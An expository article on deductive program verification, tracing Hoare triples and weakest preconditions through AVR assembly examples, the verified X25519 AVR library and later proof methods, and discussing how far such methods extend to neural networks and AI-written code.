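# Verifying AI components with the methods used for hand-optimised machine code, and where those methods stop scaling

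## What deductive verification is and what counts as an AI component

Deductive verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program does its task correctly on every permitted input. A person describes the task in logic, a tool turns that description and the program text into logical formulas, and an automated prover or a person proves them. Computer scientists worked out the theory for ordinary programs around 1970, and engineers now use it where a hidden mistake would have serious consequences, as in cryptography. Its scope in artificial intelligence depends on what "AI component" means, since the term can refer to an ordinary program or to a set of numbers produced by training.

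### Contracts and weakest preconditions

A contract describes the task. Its precondition is what the caller must ensure before the code runs, and its postcondition is what the code must then deliver. The usual notation derives from *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), where Hoare wrote P{Q}R to mean that if assertion P is true before program Q starts, assertion R will be true when Q completes. Such a claim is called a Hoare triple, and most later authors write it as {P} Q {R}.

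Hoare's worked example was a program that divides x by y using repeated subtraction, counting the subtractions in q and keeping the remainder in r. The postcondition is that x = r + y × q and that r is smaller than y. When y = 0, the program subtracts zero forever, but Hoare still needed no precondition because the triple covers only runs that finish. This weaker guarantee is called partial correctness. Blatter, Kosmatov and colleagues (2024), in *An Efficient VCGen-based Modular Verification of Relational Properties*, define contracts in the same way and leave termination to a separate proof.

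Anyone verifying a larger program that calls the division routine can rely on the routine's contract and ignore its code. As Hoare pointed out, a programmer can therefore always replace a subroutine with another that meets the same contract, and the rest of the proof still holds.

A contract still has to become a formula that a prover can work on. Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, supplied a way to do this. For a piece of code S and a postcondition R, the weakest precondition wp(S, R) is the condition on the starting state that holds exactly when S is certain to finish with R true. It is "weakest" in that it rules out no starting state from which the code would have succeeded. Two rules are enough for code without branches or loops:

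```
wp(x := E, R)   =  R with E written in place of x
wp(S1; S2, R)   =  wp(S1, wp(S2, R))
```

The calculation therefore runs backwards from the end of the program. In one of Dijkstra's examples, the code is m := x and the postcondition is that m is the larger of x and y, meaning that m equals x or y, m ≥ x and m ≥ y. Replacing m with x in the postcondition and simplifying leaves x ≥ y, which is the exact condition under which the assignment makes the postcondition true. The code meets a contract with precondition P whenever P implies wp(S, R), and this implication is called the verification condition.

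### A 16-bit subtraction in two instructions

AVR microcontrollers are small processors whose registers each hold one byte, a number from 0 to 255. To subtract 16-bit numbers on such a chip, a programmer splits each number into a high and a low byte and proceeds as in school arithmetic: low part first, then the high part less any borrow. The manufacturer's manual has this very pair of instructions as an example, in Microchip's *Status Register (SREG) and Boolean Formula*:

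```
sub r2, r0     ; subtract the low bytes
sbc r3, r1     ; subtract the high bytes and the borrow
```

Registers r3 and r2 hold the high and low bytes of A, and r1 and r0 hold those of B. A one-bit flag, C, records whether a subtraction had to borrow. Let [X < Y] stand for 1 if X is less than Y and for 0 otherwise. The two instructions then have the following effects, where every right-hand side uses the values from before the instruction:

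```
sub:   r2 := (r2 − r0) mod 256          C := [r2 < r0]
sbc:   r3 := (r3 − r1 − C) mod 256      C := [r3 < r1 + C]
```

"Mod 256" means a result below zero wraps round, so −1 becomes 255. These lines are a small machine model, a formal description of what instructions do to registers and flags. They restate Microchip's manual in arithmetic. The subtraction in `sbc` comes from the manual's *Description*, and the flag rule for `sub` comes from its *Status Register and Boolean Formula*.

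The precondition is that A = 256·r3 + r2 and B = 256·r1 + r0, with a byte in every register. A and B are names for the original numbers and keep their values while the registers change. The postcondition R is that the register pair holds the difference and that the flag is set exactly when A is less than B:

```
256·r3 + r2 = (A − B) mod 65536     and     C = [A < B]
```

Working backwards, the first step is wp(sbc, R). It comes from R by writing the new value of r3 in place of r3 and the new value of C in place of C:

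```
256·((r3 − r1 − C) mod 256) + r2 = (A − B) mod 65536
and   [r3 < r1 + C] = [A < B]
```

This must hold between the two instructions. Passing back over `sub` replaces r2 with (r2 − r0) mod 256, and C with [r2 < r0], or c for short:

```
256·((r3 − r1 − c) mod 256) + ((r2 − r0) mod 256) = (A − B) mod 65536
and   [r3 < r1 + c] = [A < B]
```

The verification condition is that the precondition implies these two lines for all values of the four registers. Taking a remainder mod 256 adds 256 here exactly when the subtraction borrows, so the low byte of the result is r2 − r0 + 256c. Similarly, the high byte is r3 − r1 − c + 256d, where d is short for [r3 < r1 + c]. When we multiply the high byte by 256 and add the low byte, the terms −256c and +256c cancel, leaving A − B + 65536d. This number consists of two bytes, so it lies between 0 and 65535 and therefore equals (A − B) mod 65536. The same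 range implies that d is 1 exactly when A − B is negative, so d = [A < B].

For example, if A is 0x0100 (256) and B is 0x0001 (1), the low bytes give 0 − 1, so r2 becomes 255 and C becomes 1. The high bytes then give 1 − 0 − 1 = 0 with no borrow, so the result is 0x00FF (255) and C is clear, as the contract requires. If the programmer had used `sub` for the high byte too, nothing would cancel the +256c, and the result would be 0x01FF (511).

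### Who or what proves the condition

For longer programs, a verification-condition generator does the backward calculation or an equivalent one. *Formally Validating a Practical Verification Condition Generator* (Parthasarathy, Müller and Summers, 2021) describes the stages in Boogie, a widely used generator. Boogie first cuts each loop at an assertion the programmer supplied. It then gives variables new names at each assignment, which turns assignments into equations, and finally computes the formula.

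The formula usually goes to an SMT solver, an automated prover for formulas that mix logic with arithmetic, arrays or fixed-width machine words. The solver searches for values that make the formula false. If it proves that none exist, the condition holds. If it finds some, they give an input on which the code may break its contract, such as 0x0100 and 0x0001 for the faulty subtraction. The solver may also run out of time, leaving the condition neither proved nor disproved.

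With proof assistants such as Lean, Isabelle and HOL Light, a person or an AI writes the proof and the assistant checks every step. Parthasarathy and colleagues used one to guard against errors in Boogie itself, which is more than 30,000 lines of C#. Their version of Boogie produces a certificate for a successful run, which Isabelle uses to check that the program is correct if the formula is true. The certificate does not cover the solver's verdict on the formula or some of Boogie's early translation steps. These remain in the trusted base, which is everything that the proof does not check but that must be right for the proof to apply to the running system. For the subtraction, the trusted base also includes the two lines of machine model and the chip.

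Loops need the most human input, because a tool cannot work backwards through a loop that may run any number of times. The programmer has to supply an invariant, an assertion that is true every time the loop comes round. One of the earliest program proofs, written by Alan Turing in 1949, concerns a routine that computes the factorial n! using only additions. In *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)*, Filliâtre redid the proof in Why3, a modern verification platform. Under the contract, the routine must return n! for any n ≥ 0. A counter r climbs from 0 to n, and the invariant of the outer loop is that r lies between 0 and n and that a second variable, u, equals r!. When the loop stops, r equals n, so u is n!. Filliâtre also proves that the loop ends, using the fact that n − r shrinks on every pass and can't go below zero.

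### Why testing cannot replace the proof

The 16-bit subtraction has 2^32 possible pairs of inputs, about four billion, and a laptop can try them all in minutes. Trying every input is a valid proof, but it is only possible when the inputs are very small. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, considered a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers in tens of microseconds and calculated that all 2^54 products would take more than 10,000 years. Computers are far faster now, but the integers are also larger. Schoolderman, Moerman and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Verification of Optimized Code*, proved the correctness of an X25519 key-exchange library for AVR chips, in which multiplying two 256-bit integers is a central operation. That multiplication has 2^512 possible pairs of inputs, roughly 10^154. At a billion billion multiplications a second, trying them all would take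 more than 10^128 years.

A tester can only try a sample of inputs, which works if mistakes are common. The faulty subtraction above goes wrong on almost half of all inputs, so a handful of random tests would expose it. Errors in carry handling can be much rarer. *CVE-2014-3570 openssl* (Kaigorodov, 2015) reports a flaw in the routine that the OpenSSL encryption library used to square large numbers. It puts the chance of a wrong result on a random input at 1 in 2^128 on the affected 64-bit platforms. At a billion random tests a second, a tester would wait on average about 10^22 years for the first failure.

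Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none, and that a convincing demonstration of correctness has to use the internal structure of the mechanism. The proof of the subtraction uses that structure by following the code one instruction at a time, and a few lines of algebra cover all four billion cases.

### A neural network, its code and its weights

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms several weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum and applies a simple function to the results. A common choice of function is ReLU, max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The multipliers and the constants are the network's weights. With one such layer and a final weighted sum, the whole computation is

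```
y = W2 · max(0, W1·x + b1) + b2
```

where W1 and W2 are tables of multipliers and b1 and b2 lists of constants. Training sets all these numbers by adjusting them in small steps until the outputs on example data are good enough. Large models have billions of weights and use other operations besides ReLU, though weighted sums still make up most of the arithmetic.

Suppose that x is a single number, that the layer forms the two sums x and −x, and that the final step adds the results. The network then computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which is the absolute value of x. If one weight in the final step changes from 1 to −1, the output becomes max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which is just x. The same program runs both networks, so a proof that it evaluates the formula correctly for any weights covers both. But the original network's output is never negative, while the changed network outputs −1 when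 x = −1. A proof about the program alone therefore cannot establish whether a particular network's output is ever negative.

People use "AI component" for things on either side of this divide, and for something else too. Often they mean code that runs any network of a given shape. Such code includes kernels, which are small programs, usually for a graphics processor, that each carry out one operation such as a matrix multiplication. It also includes the compilers that turn a model's description into machine code and the samplers that pick a chatbot's next word from the model's output. All of this is ordinary software, and a formula like the one above can be the core of its contract.

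"AI component" can also mean code that an AI system wrote. A Hoare triple consists of a precondition, a program and a postcondition. It doesn't record who wrote the program, so a sorting routine from a language model needs the same proof as one from a person. The precondition and postcondition, which form the contract, deserve more suspicion. If the AI wrote them too, somebody has to check that they describe what the users want.

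"AI component" can also mean the function defined by one particular set of trained weights, such as an image classifier that decides whether a car should brake. Its code may be a few hundred lines that everyone trusts, in which case any errors would be in the weights.

### Four assumptions

From the start, Hoare required that the intentions of a program's user be expressible as assertions about variables, at the end of the run or at points during it, and that the machine obey the axioms used in the proof. For code like the subtraction, the method rests on four assumptions.

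1. The code does not change. The proof concerns `sub` followed by `sbc`, and it lapses if anyone alters either instruction. Retraining a network can alter every weight at once.

2. The state is finite, and the model of it is exact. Here the state is four bytes and a flag. Hoare noted that machines may treat overflow in different ways, for instance by wrapping round or by stopping at the largest number, and that a proof resting on one treatment need not hold under another. On a chip that stopped at zero instead of wrapping, 0x0100 − 0x0001 would come out as 0x0000.

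3. Someone can write down what the code should do. Subtraction has a definition that owes nothing to these two instructions. Nobody has a comparable definition, in terms of pixels, of a picture that contains a pedestrian.

4. The parts have a purpose that an intermediate assertion can state. After `sub`, r2 holds the low byte of the answer and C the borrow; in Turing's routine, u equals r!. The designers of a network choose how many weighted sums each layer has, but training sets the weights, and nobody decides beforehand what any one sum in the middle is for.

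## How a hand-optimised assembly library was verified

Code that meets all four assumptions can still be hard to verify if it is long and optimised for speed. The X25519 library that Schoolderman and colleagues proved correct has over 3,000 lines of AVR assembly and about 300 lines of C, and was the fastest then available for AVR chips. They used Why3, the platform in which Filliâtre redid Turing's factorial proof. Their proof reuses parts of *Verifying Branch-Free Assembly Code in Why3* (2017), in which Schoolderman verified some shorter multiplication routines for AVR chips.

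X25519 lets two people agree on a secret over a public line. Both start from a public point P on a curve whose points can be added together. One person picks a secret integer a and sends aP, the sum of a copies of P. The other picks b and sends bP. Both can then compute abP, while an eavesdropper who sees only aP and bP has no known practical way to do so. The coordinates are integers modulo p = 2^255 − 19. The library computes a multiple of P in 255 steps, each with nine multiplications or squarings of 256-bit numbers. Each number takes up 32 bytes. An AVR chip has 32 one-byte registers and needs some of them for memory addresses, so not even one number fits, and the code constantly moves bytes between registers and memory.

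μNaCl, the cryptography collection that the library comes from, has a fast version and a small one, in which multiplication and squaring are slightly slower but take up much less space. The team verified the small version.

### Modelling the chip and checking the model

The work began with a machine model written like the two lines for `sub` and `sbc`, but covering every instruction in the library. Each instruction became a function with a contract in WhyML, Why3's programming language. The model represented the registers, the data memory and the stack as three separate maps from addresses to integers, and required every stored value to always lie between 0 and 255.

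The model leaves out much of the chip. An AVR `add` instruction changes six flags (Moerman 2021, *Asm3*, a thesis by a member of the team). The library's assembly reads only the carry flag and a spare bit called T, so the model includes only those two. Omitting the others is safe because a proof that uses no information about a flag holds for any value of that flag.

An error in the model is more dangerous, since the proof would then describe a chip that doesn't exist. The official manual defines the carry flag bit by bit. For `subi`, which subtracts a constant K from a register value r and leaves r′, the rule is as follows, where top(v) is the highest bit of v:

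```
C := (not top(r) and top(K)) or (top(K) and top(r′)) or (top(r′) and not top(r))
```

For 5 − 10, r′ is 251. The top bit of 251 is 1 and that of 5 is 0, so the last bracket is true and C is set. A person can compare this line with the manual symbol by symbol, but it would be unwieldy in a proof about hundreds of subtractions, where the only thing that matters is whether r was less than K.

Schoolderman and colleagues therefore described the instruction twice. The body of the WhyML function follows the manual's formula, while its contract specifies that r′ = (r − K) mod 256 and C = [r < K]. The provers showed that the body meets the contract, and all later proofs rely on the contract alone. For `subi`, this check also exposed a mistake in online documentation.

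Giving each instruction a body also shows that its contract can be satisfied, because some actual code meets it. If the team had assumed the contracts as axioms instead, two of them might have contradicted each other, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. Schoolderman also considered turning the 2017 model into a simulator and testing it against a reference implementation, but that version of Why3 could not generate the code. A person still has to read the bodies to check that they match the manual.

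### Translating the code and stating its contracts

With the model in place, translation is mechanical. The assembly line `sbc r3, r19` becomes the function call `sbc r3 r19`, so a reader can compare the two side by side. For the few branches in the multiplication code, the model also needed a function that raises an exception when the program takes the branch.

The contracts have to speak about large numbers, while the model only has bytes. Schoolderman bridged the gap with a function called uint:

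```
uint n A b  =  A[b] + 2^8·A[b+1] + ... + 2^(8(n−1))·A[b+n−1]
```

This uint is the number held in n consecutive bytes of map A, starting at address b. The contract of a 16-bit multiplication then needs only one line, which requires the four bytes starting at r12 to hold the product of the two-byte numbers initially stored starting at r2 and r7. Provers handle sums of unspecified length badly, so Why3 writes out each uint in full before passing them a formula.

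That 16-bit routine has 13 instructions. It forms four products of single bytes and adds them in the right positions. The hard part of the proof was showing that the last addition in each group never leaves a carry. At first Schoolderman added assertions by hand, and longer routines needed more and more of them. A single lemma, that the product of two bytes is at most 255 × 255, replaced them all. With it, the prover CVC4 verified the 16-bit routine in less than a second and a 48-bit routine of 136 lines in 33 seconds, with no annotation other than the contract.

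C code calls the X25519 routines, so their contracts also require each routine to write only to permitted memory, leave the stack intact and follow the C calling convention on which registers must be unchanged when it returns.

### Cutting a multiplication into blocks

For longer numbers the library uses Karatsuba's method, which needs three half-size products instead of four. It splits each number into a high and a low half, so that A = 2^w·Ah + Al and B = 2^w·Bh + Bl, and computes

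```
L = Al·Bl       H = Ah·Bh       M = (Al − Ah)·(Bl − Bh)
A·B = L + 2^w·(L + H − M) + 2^(2w)·H
```

The formula works because L + H − M equals Al·Bh + Ah·Bl, the two cross products that the method avoids computing separately.

M can be negative, so the code multiplies the absolute values of the two differences and then restores the sign. It avoids a branch by using the borrow from each subtraction. The instruction `sbc r0, r0` subtracts r0 and the borrow from r0, which leaves 0 if there was no borrow and 255 if there was. The code then XORs each byte of the difference with this mask and subtracts the mask, which negates the difference if the mask is 255 and leaves it unchanged if the mask is 0. In a one-byte example, 3 − 5 gives 254 with a borrow. Flipping its bits gives 1, and 1 − 255 wraps round to 2, which is |3 − 5|.

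There are too many instructions here for a prover to handle at once. Why3 lets the user enclose a stretch of code in an abstract block with its own contract, and the rest of the proof then uses only the contract. Schoolderman divided each Karatsuba routine into seven blocks, following the designers' own comments in the source code. One block in the 64-bit routine has 28 instructions, which its contract reduces to three facts: four registers hold |Al − Ah|, another four hold |Bl − Bh|, and T is 0 exactly when both subtractions borrowed or neither did.

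Moerman later measured how much irrelevant hypotheses slow the provers. The thesis presents a Why3 plugin that drops hypotheses with no apparent bearing on the goal, and reports tests on the 64-bit routine, which has 286 instructions. Z3 proved the block that computes L in 11.7 seconds with the filter on and 75.7 seconds with it off. For one pair of goals, CVC4's time rose from 0.12 to 28.87 seconds with the filter off. Near the end of the routine, where the most hypotheses had accumulated, some provers failed without the filter on goals that stated only that a load or store used a valid address.

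The contracts of the blocks changed between the two projects. In 2017 they were contextual, meaning that each one said which part of Karatsuba's algorithm the block carried out. In the X25519 proof they are local, and each one relates the state after the block only to the state just before it. The block that adds H to L in the 64-bit routine illustrates the difference. Moerman's version has a local contract, and a contextual one for the same block would be roughly as follows:

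```
contextual:  r10–r13, followed by the result registers, hold L + 2^32·H
local:       result registers = (old r14–r17) + (old r18–r21)·(old r22–r25)
```

Contextual contracts became unwieldy once Karatsuba's method was nested. The 128-bit multiplication contains three 64-bit ones, so a contextual contract has to state where a block belongs in the inner multiplication and where that multiplication belongs in the outer one. Local contracts omit this context, and Schoolderman and colleagues found that they also made the provers' work slightly easier in some blocks. However, with local contracts a person easily loses track of the proof's goal in code this long. Where a later step needed the context, the team could restate it as a separate assertion.

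Squaring uses a similar formula with (Al − Ah)² in place of M. A square is never negative, so there is no sign to restore, and five blocks were enough.

### Ghost registers and ghost arguments

Blocks also required extra annotations. The model keeps all registers in a single map, so after a block it was known only that the map had changed, and the user had to state which registers were still the same. A separate variable for each register would avoid this, because Why3 tracks changes to separate variables automatically. But Moerman explains that Why3 also requires it to be known in advance whether two arguments of a function are the same variable. This is a problem for AVR code, where both `add r2, r3` and `add r2, r2` are legal.

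The solution was to keep a second copy of the registers, as separate ghost variables, alongside the map. Ghost code exists only for the proof, and Why3 guarantees that it cannot affect what the real code does. At the end of each block, ghost statements update the copies of the registers that the block changed, and the block's contract requires the copies and the map to agree. Since the other copies were not updated, the other registers must have kept their values. This halved the number of assertions in Schoolderman's 2017 proofs.

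Memory addresses needed a different technique. The routines for addition, subtraction and reduction modulo p repeatedly read a byte, change it and write it back. The team wrote a function for this sequence, proved its contract once and called it repeatedly. But after a few calls, the provers could no longer show that the code stayed within its own memory.

The cause was a kind of load and store instruction that adds one to the address register after each access. Suppose a routine makes 16 stores in a row. The hypotheses then define each address in terms of the one before:

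```
p1 = p0 + 1,   p2 = p1 + 1,   ...   p16 = p15 + 1
```

Each of these addresses is spread over two registers in a new version of the register map. To find the address of the last store, a prover has to work back through every earlier version, although a person can see it at a glance. The team therefore gave the load and store functions a ghost argument holding the expected address, such as p0 + 3, and a precondition that the address registers contain exactly this value. This gives the prover an extra check, but once it has confirmed the precondition, everything that follows can refer to p0 + 3 directly.

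### Discharging the goals

Why3 splits the verification conditions into separate goals and can send each one to several provers. The team used CVC3, CVC4, Z3 and E, and counted a goal as proved when one of them succeeded. CVC3 and CVC4 proved the vast majority. The results for the assembly routines follow. Annotations are the assertions and contract clauses that a person had to write.

| Routine | Instructions | Annotations | Goals | CPU time (s) |
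|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128-bit multiplication | 1078 | 122 | 300 | 1504.6 |
| 256-bit multiplication | 693 | 85 | 506 | 2000.1 |
| 128-bit squaring | 672 | 26 | 135 | 363.8 |
| 256-bit squaring | 493 | 38 | 359 | 1796.6 |
| Subtraction of p | 103 | 12 | 84 | 184.0 |
| Reduction from 512 to 256 bits | 305 | 41 | 182 | 155.3 |
| Addition modulo p | 242 | 52 | 209 | 156.4 |
| Subtraction modulo p | 242 | 53 | 212 | 119.6 |
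| Multiplication by 121666 modulo p | 138 | 56 | 149 | 393.0 |
| Total | 3966 | 485 | 2136 | 6673.4 |

The obstacle was human time rather than machine time, as the provers needed less than two hours in all. The length of a routine is a poor guide to how much human time it takes. The 128-bit squaring has one annotation for every 26 instructions, while the multiplication by 121666 has one for every two or three and took 16 hours of work, despite having only 138 instructions. Schoolderman and colleagues estimate the effort for the whole project at about ten weeks, but call that figure unreliable.

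Proof time, however, grows quickly with the length of the code. In the 2017 work, going from a 48-bit to a 96-bit Karatsuba routine multiplied the number of lines by 3.6 and the proof time by 17, from 52 to 906 seconds. Extra annotations would have reduced the time, but Schoolderman preferred to let the computer run longer because writing them was the largest bottleneck.

After a change to the code, automated provers can re-prove most goals at the press of a button, but the proofs can fail when the tools change. Moerman reports that only one version of one prover, often CVC4 1.4, could prove some goals, and that newer versions of CVC4 took much longer or failed. Why3 1.0 encoded conditions such as "every value is between 0 and 255" differently. Proofs that had taken a fraction of a second then ran for over a minute without success or ran out of memory, so the team stayed with version 0.88.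 Anyone can replay the proofs from the files that squell (2021) published as *verified-x25519-for-avr*, although some may time out on a much slower computer.

### From the assembly to the final contract

The C code combines the assembly routines into the full key exchange. The team translated it into WhyML by hand, using the same basic memory operations as the AVR model so that both parts of the proof had a common basis. They copied the contracts of the assembly routines without the clauses about calling conventions. Each C array got its own memory map so that the proof would not depend on where the compiler places arrays. Functions that may overwrite their own input needed a second proof for that case.

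The final contract has to say what "a times P" means. A reference implementation could have served as the definition, or a complete mathematical theory of the curve. Schoolderman and colleagues wanted something that an expert could check by reading, and chose a short recursive definition known as the Montgomery ladder. In the definition below, O is the curve's zero point, and (R, R′) stands for ladder(n):

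```
ladder(0)      =  (O, P)
ladder(2n)     =  (2R, R + R′)          for n > 0
ladder(2n+1)   =  (R + R′, 2R′)
```

The first component of ladder(n) is always nP and the second is (n+1)P. Every step does one doubling and one addition, whichever line applies, using formulas that Montgomery published in 1987. These formulas work on x-coordinates alone and store each one as a ratio X:Z to avoid division. The whole specification fits on one lecture slide, but it contains no geometry. A proof that Bernstein published in 2006, outside Why3, links the formulas to the curve.

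At the end, the library has to divide X by Z. It computes the inverse of Z by raising Z to the power p − 2, which works if p is prime. This follows from Fermat's little theorem, which the team proved within Why3 using ghost code. The function that computes the power has 51 lines but produced 306 of the C code's 675 goals. It needed ghost arguments stating each intermediate result, which were more or less the original programmers' comments written as formulas.

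### What the work uncovered

The most serious discovery was an error in the 256-bit multiplication and squaring routines. Both store an intermediate result on the stack, the part of memory where running code keeps temporary data. A register called the stack pointer marks how far the stack extends, and anything beyond it is free for other code to use. The original routines wrote their data beyond this point without moving the pointer. If a timer or device interrupted the chip at that moment, the code handling the interrupt could overwrite that data, and the routine would continue with corrupted values. The library's programmers had tested it well, but not with interrupts enabled. When the team enabled them, the existing tests failed.

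The team found this error by hand, not with a prover. Their first model had no instructions for reading or changing the stack pointer, and when they added them, they had to ask when a program may use that memory. They then checked the code against the conventions and found that it broke them. The model has no interrupts, so without this check the provers would probably have accepted the faulty code. The corrected routines move the stack pointer first. The proof also showed that part of the memory reserved for the final product was free at that point, which let the team cut the stack space by 32 bytes.

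Other discoveries came from goals that could not be proved. In the 2017 routines, some assertions about the input failed, and Schoolderman added more until the failing step was clear. The code stored the lowest bytes of the result before it had loaded all of the input. If the result overlapped the input in memory, the routine could overwrite bytes it had not yet read. Reordering a few instructions fixed the 48-bit and 64-bit versions. The 96-bit version had no spare registers, so its contract forbids most overlaps. A programmer who replaced the 80-bit routine with the 96-bit one could therefore get wrong results from calls that used to work.

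The large multiplication, squaring and reduction routines in the X25519 library have the same limitation. The library's own C code works within it, and the team added a keyword to the function declarations to tell other programmers about it.

The ladder code turned out to depend on two unstated conditions on the secret integer. The integer must be even, because the code swaps its two points whenever a bit differs from the one before, and an odd integer would leave a final swap undone. Its highest bit, bit 254, must also be 1, because otherwise the code would start by doubling the zero point and its numbers would no longer match the definition exactly. X25519 guarantees both conditions by first adjusting every secret to the form 2^254 + 8k. The designers chose this form for other reasons. The factor 8 protects against a mathematical attack, and the fixed high bit discourages a shortcut that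 would leak information through timing. A programmer who reused the ladder without the adjustment would get no warning.

A proof also makes it safer to delete code. The team removed two instructions from the 128-bit multiplication and one of two consecutive calls to the routine that subtracts p, and the proof still succeeded.

### What the proof leaves out and takes for granted

The proof did not cover timing leaks. An attacker who can measure how long a computation takes may learn something about the secret it uses, so programmers of such code avoid branches that depend on the secret. Most of the assembly has no conditional branches. In the multiplication routine, both sides of each branch take the same number of clock cycles and access memory in the same order. These properties come from the team's description of the code and are not part of any contract.

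The team also assumed as an axiom that 2^255 − 19 is prime. Mathematicians have no doubt about this, so the risk is small. The trusted base also includes Why3's verification-condition generator, the machine model, the hand translation of the C code, and the compiler, assembler and linker that produce the final program. Schoolderman and colleagues suggest verifying the compiler's assembly output as well, so that the C compiler would no longer need to be trusted.

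They regard the automated provers as the weakest link. During the project they discovered that one of them, Alt-Ergo 2.0, had a soundness error that could make it report a false formula as proved, and they stopped using it. Using several provers does not by itself guard against such errors, because Why3 needs only one of them to prove each goal. Agreement between provers gives better protection. Moerman's filter made this possible for the 64-bit multiplication, where at least two provers or prover versions could then prove every goal, even without Alt-Ergo 2.0.

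## Choosing a proof method, and what limits it on ordinary code

In the AVR proof, people spent most of their effort on annotations and, within the trusted base, worried most about the automated provers. Someone verifying optimised low-level code today can use that method or one that divides the work and the trust differently.

### Generated conditions and SMT solvers

The AVR team's approach needs relatively little human input, but the user has to trust a large generator and a large solver. Dafny, a programming language with built-in contracts, passes its programs to Boogie and then to the solver Z3. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan, 2025) notes that earlier researchers found soundness bugs in both Dafny's verifier and its compiler.

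Parthasarathy and colleagues' certificates check one run of Boogie at a time. Nezamabadi and colleagues instead used the proof assistant HOL4 to prove a generator correct once and for all. They defined what each statement in a subset of Dafny does, gave weakest-precondition rules for the subset, and proved the rules sound. They also verified a compiler from this subset to CakeML, a language that already had a verified compiler to machine code. The subset includes loops, arrays and recursive methods, but the programs they ran through the generator were small, such as one that swaps two array elements.

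### Symbolic execution inside a proof assistant

Amazon's s2n-bignum is a library of large-number routines for cryptography, written in ARM and x86 assembly. Its developers verify it in HOL Light without an external generator or solver. Their machine model represents the program as bytes in memory and decodes them. To prove a routine correct, HOL Light runs it with symbols in place of numbers, and a small kernel checks every inference.

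In *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code*, Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) write the library's contracts as ensures(P, Q, F). Such a contract requires every execution from a state satisfying P to eventually reach a state satisfying Q and to change only what the frame condition F allows.

A postcondition must hold after every execution, which matters because a processor's manual may leave some results undefined. After an x86 `mul`, for instance, the sign flag may be 0 or 1. In one example, a program squares x, copies the sign flag into a register that held 0, and multiplies this register by the square. The strongest correct postcondition is that the register holds either 0 or x².

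The developers have proved 1,013 properties of 615 routines in 860,000 lines of proof. A 16-instruction routine that copies a number took 180 lines, about 11 per instruction, because it has the most complex control flow in the library. A 1,033-instruction routine that computes inverses modulo 2^255 − 19 took 2,303 lines, about two per instruction.

### Circuits for the bit-level steps

Fast code often relies on bit manipulations whose arithmetic meaning is hard to see. For example, a program can average two bytes, rounding down, without needing a ninth bit for their sum:

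```
(a AND b) + ((a XOR b) >> 1)
```

This works because a + b equals 2·(a AND b) + (a XOR b). A tool can prove the expression correct without being given that identity. It turns the expression and the ordinary average into boolean circuits with the same 16 input bits, and shows that no input makes their outputs differ.

*Faster Verification of Faster Implementations* (Almeida, Alves and colleagues, 2025) adds this kind of circuit-based reasoning to EasyCrypt, a proof assistant for cryptography. Users prove the high-level algorithm by deduction and use circuits to verify obscure low-level functions. According to EasyCrypt's manual page *Tactic: circuit*, the command accepts logical propositions, Hoare triples and program equivalences, provided all the data types are finite. It either proves the goal or uses the circuit to simplify the postcondition for other proof commands.

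The team applied the method to ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on secret keys that is meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. Their implementation was the first verified one to run at speeds comparable to the fastest unverified ones on x86-64 processors. Equivalence checking also let them carry guarantees from one implementation to others with different optimisations or for different processors.

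### Linking a fast routine to a simple one

A relational contract requires two programs that start in related states to finish in related states. In s2n-bignum, one program can be a simple routine that has been proved correct and the other an optimised version. The person doing the proof defines "related". For example, the two programs must receive the same numbers and return the same result, but may leave different data in unused stack memory. A general theorem then transfers the simple routine's correctness to the optimised version.

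Some of the optimised versions came from SLOTHY, a tool that searches for a faster order of instructions. The proof checks SLOTHY's output, so nobody has to trust the tool itself. Where the original and optimised programs are identical, the proof runs them in step and gives each shared result a new name, which keeps the formulas short. Where they differ, the proof runs each program separately and compares the results. For reordered code, it uses a map from the old instruction positions to the new ones. Mazzucato and colleagues proved 15 pairs of routines equivalent in 19,000 lines. The optimisations raised the throughput of basic elliptic-curve arithmetic by up to 38%.

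The same logic can cover the timing leaks that the AVR proof left out. The model records every memory address the program uses and every branch it takes, and two runs that differ only in secret data must produce the same record. Proving this property as well lengthened the inverse routine's proof from 2,303 to 2,633 lines. The proof does not cover leaks through events that the model omits.

| Method | Automated | Supplied by a person | Trusted |
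|---|---|---|---|
| Generated conditions and SMT | Computing and proving conditions | Contracts, invariants, cuts between blocks, some lemmas | Generator, solvers, machine model or compiler |
| Symbolic execution in HOL Light | Running instructions symbolically, simplifying states | Contract, cuts, invariants, arithmetic argument | HOL Light, processor model |
| Deduction with circuits | Building and checking circuits | Contracts, high-level proof, links from types and operators to their bit-level forms | EasyCrypt, including its circuit reasoning |
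| Relational proof in HOL Light | Running and comparing two programs | Proof of the simple routine, meaning of "related", map of the changes | HOL Light, processor model |

Relational proof is attractive when a verified simple version exists and engineers keep changing the fast one. Without such a version, it is usually easiest to start with generated conditions, and engineers can use the other methods where the solvers fail.

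### Where the methods slow down

Multiplication is a common obstacle. SMT solvers are good at linear arithmetic, in which variables can be added and compared but multiplied only by constants. When integer variables multiply each other, no algorithm can decide every formula, so solvers rely on heuristics. Translating the numbers into bits makes the problem finite but large. A textbook circuit for multiplying two 64-bit numbers starts with 4,096 one-bit products, and one for 256-bit numbers starts with 65,536. Even a simple law such as a·(b + c) = a·b + a·c is then hard to recognise from the bits.

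Solvers also need help with statements about all values of a variable, because they have to choose which values to try. According to Topos Institute slides on Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, users must mark the patterns that guide this choice. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, found a few other goals that the solvers could not prove, including one about rearranging an 8 × 8 block of bits in an encryption routine. These goals had to be proved in Isabelle.

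Pointers make proofs harder because two of them may refer to overlapping memory. With ten pointers, a proof may have to check 45 pairs for overlap. Separation logic, an extension of Hoare's logic, shortens this work with the formula P * Q, which means that P and Q describe separate parts of memory. It helps less when code overlaps its data on purpose, as fast network software often does. In a proof of one such program, presented in the 2026 summit abstracts (seL4, 2026), the team had to analyse the overlaps by hand.

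The facts that accumulate during a proof can become a burden too. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) verified part of a widely used compression library written in C. A single goal, written out with everything known at that point, could exceed 100,000 lines. Checking one file could take hours and 20 gigabytes of memory.

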